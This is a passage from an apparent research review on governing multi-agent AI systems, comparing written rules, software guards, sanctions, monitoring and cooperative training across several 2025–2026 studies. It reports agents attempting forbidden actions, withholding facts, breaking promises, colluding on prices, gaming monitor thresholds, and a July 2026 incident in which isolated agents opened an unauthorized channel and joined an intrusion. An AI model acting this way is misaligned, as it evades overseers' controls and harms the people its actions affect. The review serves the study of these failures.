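The constitution was a short paragraph that explained when the restriction applied, which changes to the file did not remove it, and what the agent could do instead. With it, the agents never attempted a violation. With the software guard, they attempted violations in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. The agent kept control after each block, and in 44 of those episodes it finished the task properly.

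The constitution and the guard did equally well on completed violations, but the constitution works only if the agent keeps following it. When a separate study varied the wording of the task, violations rose to 1.7% under the constitution and stayed at zero with the guard, which suggests that the agent may not keep following the constitution. Even zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. The constitution still did far better than the brief rule, so a developer who can only write instructions has good reason to explain a rule fully.

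A second guard let some violations through because it relied on a less dependable record of permissions. Abdullah X cautions that the rules also gave the agent different information, so the results don't rank written rules against software in general. The main study also didn't test teamwork, because only the planning agent made decisions. In a smaller test, three further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, committed no violations under either the constitution or the better guard, but no known rerun covers the strongest models of 2026.

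*From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) found a clearer advantage for software enforcement in a business system. With the same model and scenarios, removing the code checks let violations reach the reader. The checks also kept working when the researchers switched between three models.

Telling agents about an enforced limit can change their behavior. In another POLIS study, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and software capped every request at 30. When agents that needed less than 30 could see the cap, they asked for exactly 30 in 23 of 512 decisions, compared with 2 of 512 when the number was hidden. Adding a sentence that told them to request only what they needed reduced this to zero.

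### What enforcement costs

Escalating an order delays it until the manager responds, and locking a resource makes other agents wait. But enforcement doesn't always slow the whole task. The monitored TraceFix teams finished faster than teams given only instructions, probably because they spent less time stuck.

Strict enforcement can also block useful work. The TraceFix mediator had the fewest deadlocks, but its teams met every objective in fewer than half of their runs. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. If a monitor instead rejects a bad request and lets the agent choose its next step, the system is slightly less safe but finishes much more work.

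*AgentLTL* (2026) found a similar pattern in single agents that had to use tools in a prescribed order. Blocking a wrong call and warning the agent improved compliance for five of seven models, and the weakest models gained the most. Ending the run after a violation was the worst setting for four of the seven, because the agent had no chance to recover. Rules can also be stricter than the task requires. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced correct answers while breaking the procedure, and Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure well but often got the answer wrong.

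The harm from cases the designer missed, such as the supplier's possible bankruptcy, is the hardest to measure. An agent can report such a problem to the manager in a free-text field, but only if it recognizes the problem. An agent that withholds facts, as o3 did in the information-sharing game, could leave the field blank. Penalties might deter this, and they matter more when agents' interests conflict, but the manufacturer could impose one only after discovering what the agent had left out. Training the agent to volunteer such facts, or choosing a model that already does, may be the only way to get them to the manager in time.

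## Agents with conflicting interests

The purchasing and quality agents were both trying to choose the cheaper supplier, but an outside broker's agent may not be. If the broker earns a larger commission from Northgate than from Harbor, its agent gains when the manufacturer overlooks the $6,000 of freight. Asking that agent a better question only gives it another chance to conceal the freight cost. To get the truth, the manufacturer has to ensure that concealing the cost leaves the broker worse off, or deal with an agent trained to cooperate.

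### When talk helps

Economists call free, non-binding messages cheap talk. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such messages can carry information when the parties' interests are close enough, but can also be uninformative.

In the stag hunt, a standard game, hunters do best if they all go after the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone goes hungry. Nobody gains by falsely promising to join in, so talk works well. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites a test with four language-model agents in which letting each broadcast a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a rise from 0% to 100% with reasoning models. But when *Byzantine Cheap Talk* tested groups with one agent that always signaled cooperation and then defected, the group never fully cooperated. Agents running some models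 gave up on cooperating after noticing the betrayal. Others kept trying to cooperate, which left the defector better off.

Honesty doesn't solve the problem either. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained agents to maximize their own scores in a coin-dividing game (*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, 2025). The agents truthfully told each other how much they valued the coins, then each claimed all of them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models also break public promises easily when it serves their interests.

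### What a sanction has to cost

Suppose the manufacturer's agent and the broker's agent each hold a fact that the other needs. Disclosing it costs the holder $1,000 in bargaining power and is worth $2,000 to the partner. In the information-sharing game, by contrast, helping was free. Each side makes $1,000 if neither discloses. The table shows profits in thousands of dollars, with the manufacturer's first.

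| | Broker discloses | Broker withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer discloses | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Manufacturer withholds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The manufacturer and the broker each earn 1 more by withholding, whatever the other does. So both withhold and earn 1 each, although they would earn 2 each if both disclosed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to disclose doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so each would still earn more by withholding.

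A sanction does. Suppose the marketplace where they meet catches a withholding agent with probability p and fines its owner S. Against a partner who discloses, disclosing is at least as good as withholding when

2 ≥ 3 − p × S, or equivalently p × S ≥ 1

The condition is the same against a partner who withholds. With a fine of $4,000, the marketplace has to catch at least 25% of cases. If it catches 50%, the expected fine is $2,000 and the table becomes:

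| | Broker discloses | Broker withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer discloses | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Manufacturer withholds | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Disclosing now pays 1 more whatever the partner does. A fine of $1,250 would require a detection rate of 80%, and a fine below $1,000 would fail even if the marketplace caught every case. If the marketplace also mistakenly fines honest agents with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f) × S ≥ 1. With f at 10% and a $4,000 fine, the marketplace has to catch 35% of real cases instead of 25%.

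The calculation assumes that the fine affects the decisions of the agent or whoever instructs it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists other penalties that suit software, such as disabling an agent's communication channels, taking away its tools or restricting its network access.

Someone also has to apply the penalty to the right agent. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents pay to punish one another in a game where players contribute to a shared fund. In the human version, this raised final contributions by about 12 tokens, but among the language-model agents, contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish the agents that had contributed more. The measurements are rough because the software counted unreadable punishment decisions as zero. The result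 also may not hold for frontier models.

### The institutional view

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, base a theory of AI safety on incentives like these. They argue that training cannot guarantee good behavior, for three reasons. A model may acquire goals that its developer never intended. It may then treat safety instructions as non-binding and deceive its overseers. And agents that each behave well alone may drift into collusion when they interact, which tests of single agents can't detect.

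One proposal is to design the environment so that following the rules is each agent's best option. A "governance graph" sets out who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry a penalty, and how the system records and reviews evidence. The proposal is meant to supplement training, not replace it.

The third reason is the most persuasive because it requires no hidden goals. Two pricing agents can collude simply by following an instruction to maximize profit. The first two reasons also partly count against institutions, since an agent that can deceive its overseers may also deceive the monitor, which would lower p and make the same fine less effective.

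Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws on research into human institutions to propose seven principles:

- Agents that use a shared resource should contribute to it.
- Authority should be accountable and open to challenge.
- Tasks that need different standards, such as producing work and evaluating it, should be separate.
- Agents should form judgments independently.
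- The rules should reward criticism and correction.
- Humans should set the goals and the acceptable risks.
- The rules should change as evidence comes in.

In a journal for AI researchers, for example, an agent's operator might have to earn credits by reviewing papers before submitting one. But Törnberg warns that rules designed for people may not work for agents. A bad reputation is a weak penalty when an agent's owner can replace it with a fresh copy, so penalties have to fall on the person or organization that runs it. He therefore proposes testing each principle by placing matched populations of agents under different rules.

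He also discusses the July 2026 incident, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation during cybersecurity evaluations. They found an unauthorized channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed their own conventions and division of labor. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. The formal rules did not cover these conventions, and the isolation rule had no effect once the agents found a way around it.

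*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies similar ideas to the modules inside a single system. Even there, Chai expects good design to make misalignment disadvantageous, detectable and correctable, but not to eliminate it.

### Four ways to reward cooperation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared rules that could make cooperation worthwhile in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma above. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each agent to maximize its own points, and every model played with every other.

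The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what agents earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. A model can score above 100% if its partners pay it, or below 0% if they exploit it.

| Rule | All six models | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 13% | −13% |
| Play repeatedly with the same partner | 59% | 65% | 50% |
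| Change partners, but see their recent record | 32% | 20% | 34% |
| Same, with their partners' records too | 23% | 9% | 26% |
| Let a mediator choose for those who delegate | 70% | 85% | 24% |
| Sign a contract with payments for each action | 80% | 114% | 45% |

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller reputation system can all sustain full cooperation among rational players. In practice, contracts did more than three times as well as the fuller reputation system. The right choice also depended on the model. GPT-4o earned more from repetition than from mediation, while Gemini 3 Flash earned more from mediation.

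Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. With no rule, the more cooperative models lost users and average payoffs fell to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, payoffs rose to 99% or more. This is a serious objection to relying on training alone, because users may abandon a cooperative model that keeps losing money. But the games were very simple, and contracts need someone to enforce the payments. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so small differences mean little.

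### Collusion in a simulated market

Cooperation between agents can also harm everyone else. In a companion experiment, also reported in a paper titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to stop agents from colluding in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. They couldn't exchange messages, but they could see quantities, prices, market shares and profits from up to 30 past rounds. The firms could avoid competing and charge customers more by specializing in different products.

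The researchers measured how much each firm specialized and how concentrated each market was. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, so an equal split between two firms gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a 90–10 split gives 0.82. They compared both measures with the levels expected from firms that compete without coordinating, then graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

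The agents played under three sets of rules. The first had no restrictions, and the second added a written ban on collusion to the prompts. In the third, software checked public market data for signs of collusion and applied a fixed series of penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Continued collusion could lead to suspension from the market. A firm could earn credits toward lower penalties by competing properly for two rounds.

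The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with each of the other two. Each of the six pairings was run 15 times under each set of rules, for 90 runs per set.

| Result | No restrictions | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
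| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Monitoring with penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had mixed effects, lowering the average grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. The written constitution in the POLIS experiments worked much better, perhaps because it described a specific forbidden act and a permitted alternative. Agents can recognize such an act more easily than they can tell when ordinary specialization becomes collusion.

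The threat of penalties alone was not enough. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, acting in 81 of the 90 runs. The fines also account for some of the fall in profit, so the profit row doesn't measure only what customers saved.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the monitor measured concentration and specialization, which also determined the final grade, so agents may have learned to stay below its thresholds without competing much harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this kind of gaming. Second, firms under the third set of rules also received a notice every round about their status and how to recover. No version sent the notices without the fines, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fines. No known rerun uses stronger models from 2026.

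### Changing only who bears the loss

The Cournot experiment changed several things at once. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) introduces a method that varies only one rule and keeps the agents, their objectives, the task and what they can observe the same, so any change in behavior is caused by that rule. Chen applied the method to the rule that decides which agent bears the loss when a group fails. In a real system the loss might be a smaller budget or a shutdown, but in Chen's game the agent is eliminated.

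Three agents share 12 units of resources and have up to three rounds to pay a required amount into a common fund. The agents keep whatever they don't contribute, and the standard instructions tell them to survive and become the richest. If the fund is still short after the last round, everyone still in the game is eliminated. The five rules differ in what happens after an earlier round that falls short:

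- Under all-or-nothing, nothing happens until the end.
- Under random elimination, one agent leaves by chance.
- Under a vote, the agents choose who leaves.
- Under poorest-out, the agent with the least left leaves.
- Under richest-out, the agent with the most left leaves.

Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the fund needs 10. The two richer agents can cover this between them. Under poorest-out, though, they can withhold their contributions in the first round, let the poorest agent take the loss, and pay afterward.

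Chen tested each of the 19 ways to divide the 12 units into whole numbers with every target from 1 to 12, which gives 228 contexts. Seven populations, each made up of copies of one model, played every context under all five rules, for a total of 33,924 games. The table shows fatality, the average percentage of agents eliminated.

| Model population | All-or-nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest-out | Richest-out |
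|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Changing only the rule moved fatality by 22 points for GPT-4.1 nano and by 58 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, with the other populations in between. Advocates of redesign can fairly cite this as proof that rules affect outcomes even when the model stays the same.

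Some of that effect is mechanical, because the rules punish the same mistake differently. To allow for this, Chen simulated cooperative players that acted at random 10% of the time. Their fatality rate was 79% under random elimination but only 4% under poorest-out. All seven model populations did better than these simulated players under all-or-nothing and random elimination, but 11 to 67 points worse under poorest-out. Poorest-out was not clearly the safest rule for any population in any of the 228 contexts.

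The table also shows why a developer has to retest a rule after changing models. Richest-out was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, with 9% fatality. A developer who kept that rule and switched to Claude Haiku 4.5 would see fatality rise to 58%, the worst result for that model. All-or-nothing was safest for the other six populations, so it is a reasonable first choice, but it eliminated 41% of the Gemini 3 Pro agents.

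Chen then removed the sentence that named who would bear the loss. The test covered 17 contexts and used GPT-5.1, which had the highest fatality under poorest-out. In single-round games, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the rule named it and 22% when it didn't. Removing the sentence also raised average contributions from 29% of the required amount to 129%. Naming the poorest agent mattered more than tone, since less dramatic wording had little effect. A cooperative goal helped somewhat.

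Chen concludes that naming a target, rather than the payoffs, drives the behavior. The payoffs stayed the same, but naming the target changed what the agents knew about them. When the rule names the poorest agent, the other two know they are safe and can hold back. Without the name, any of them might be next, so all three have a reason to pay. The experiment shows that the sentence naming the target matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of singling out one agent from the effect of telling the others they are safe.

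Anonymity helped much less in games with three rounds. The poorest agent was eliminated in 65% of them, compared with 87% when the rule named it. Chen attributes this to agents working out the hidden rule from who leaves first, which they did in 65% of the reasoning traces written after a first elimination. But according to an appendix, most of these eliminations happened in the first round, before the agents had seen anyone leave. Having more rounds probably caused many of them by encouraging agents to wait.

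Agents in the game cannot communicate, and a real group would usually have other ways to share a loss. No known rerun includes models newer than these seven.

### Agents that write their own rules

A developer could let the agents choose a rule instead of predicting which one will suit a model. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested this in GovSim, a simulated fishery. Five agents each need 7 fish per round for up to 12 rounds. The remaining fish double after each catch, up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake can supply half its capacity every round.

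Any agent can propose a law written as a short Python program. Software tests the law and shows the other agents a preview of its effects, and it takes effect if a majority votes for it. A law can limit catches, impose fines, redistribute fish or expel an agent. Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Large 3, with five runs each. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone running out of food. A community that expelled members could still count as a success.

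| Lake | Fish available per round at the end | Fish needed by five agents | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the plentiful lake is uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21). In the lake that was too small, four agents could have lived on the 28 fish, and the agents often noticed this. Across all three lakes, 17% of proposed laws had a preview that named someone for removal, but only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of catch limits.

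Self-interest explains part of this. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when the preview named another agent for removal, and 3% when it named Qwen's own agent. The presentation also mattered. In a controlled test, a removal law passed 8% of the time when it took effect immediately and the preview named the victim, and 55% when it deferred the removal to a future crisis. The gap remained when voters were shown the full program, so they hadn't simply missed what the law would do.

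A shared reserve worked better than asking agents to sacrifice someone. When Rehm gave the smallest lake's community 100 fish in advance, survival without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and 10 of the 40 runs kept all five members. The shortfall was at most 7 fish a round, or 84 over the whole game, so a well-managed reserve could have saved everyone in every run. Letting the agents reason at greater length also raised survival to 27.5%, but every one of those successes involved removing members.

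Self-government doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because agents bring the same interests to the vote. A developer may find it easier to add resources or set the rule from outside than to rely on agents to approve a law that hurts one of them.

### Training agents to cooperate

The manufacturer's agent may deal with the broker's agent in a setting that has no monitor or fines. Supporters of training want the manufacturer's agent to cooperate with honest partners and resist dishonest ones in any setting.

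Ordinary reinforcement learning can make models less cooperative. When Piche and colleagues trained open models from several families to maximize their own scores, all of them became greedy, even those that had cooperated at first. Rewarding agents for the group's total score made them cooperative but easy to exploit.

To avoid both problems, the researchers adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. It takes the usual advantage, meaning how far a result beats the group's average, and adds a term for the partner:

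adjusted advantage = A + w × B × H

Here A is the agent's own advantage from the action, B is the partner's, and w is a fixed weight. H is the sum of the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, with recent ones counting more. Suppose a generous offer has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for the partner, and w is 1. If the agent has been doing well with this partner and H is 2, the adjusted advantage is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, and training encourages the offer. If the agent has been doing badly and H is −2, the adjusted advantage is −2.5, and training discourages the offer. The agent learns to return good treatment and to stop being generous when a partner exploits it.

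Piche and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the coin game Trust-and-Split. In each round, one agent values every coin at 10 and the other at 1, and neither knows at first which value it has. They exchange messages, and then each claims a number of coins. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all. The table shows average points per round, with the first agent's score first.

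| Pairing | Points |
|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Unconditionally cooperative with the same | 49.9, 49.9 |
| Unconditionally cooperative with greedy | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with the same | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with unconditionally cooperative | 44.9, 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from full cooperation in exchange for much better protection against greedy partners, to whom they lost little. They also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated.

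A harder test pairs an agent with a partner that learns to exploit it. The researchers trained new agents against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason briefly. The new agents learned to beat it, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, new agents trained the same way learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned them the most.

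The study also compared training against prompting the model to play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The model followed this strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but prompting did not produce reliable cooperation in the coin game or in a similar game without messages. For this small model, training had an effect that those prompts did not.

The training was unreliable, however. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. When the researchers tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. They tested only two-player games, and no one is known to have tested the method on a frontier model.

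The trained agent protects itself by imposing its own sanction, giving partners less in later rounds if they cheat. This works because the game reveals every claim and every coin's value after each round, and the partners meet again. A broker who conceals the freight charge may go undetected until the bill arrives, and if the manufacturer never deals with that broker again, its agent has no chance to respond.
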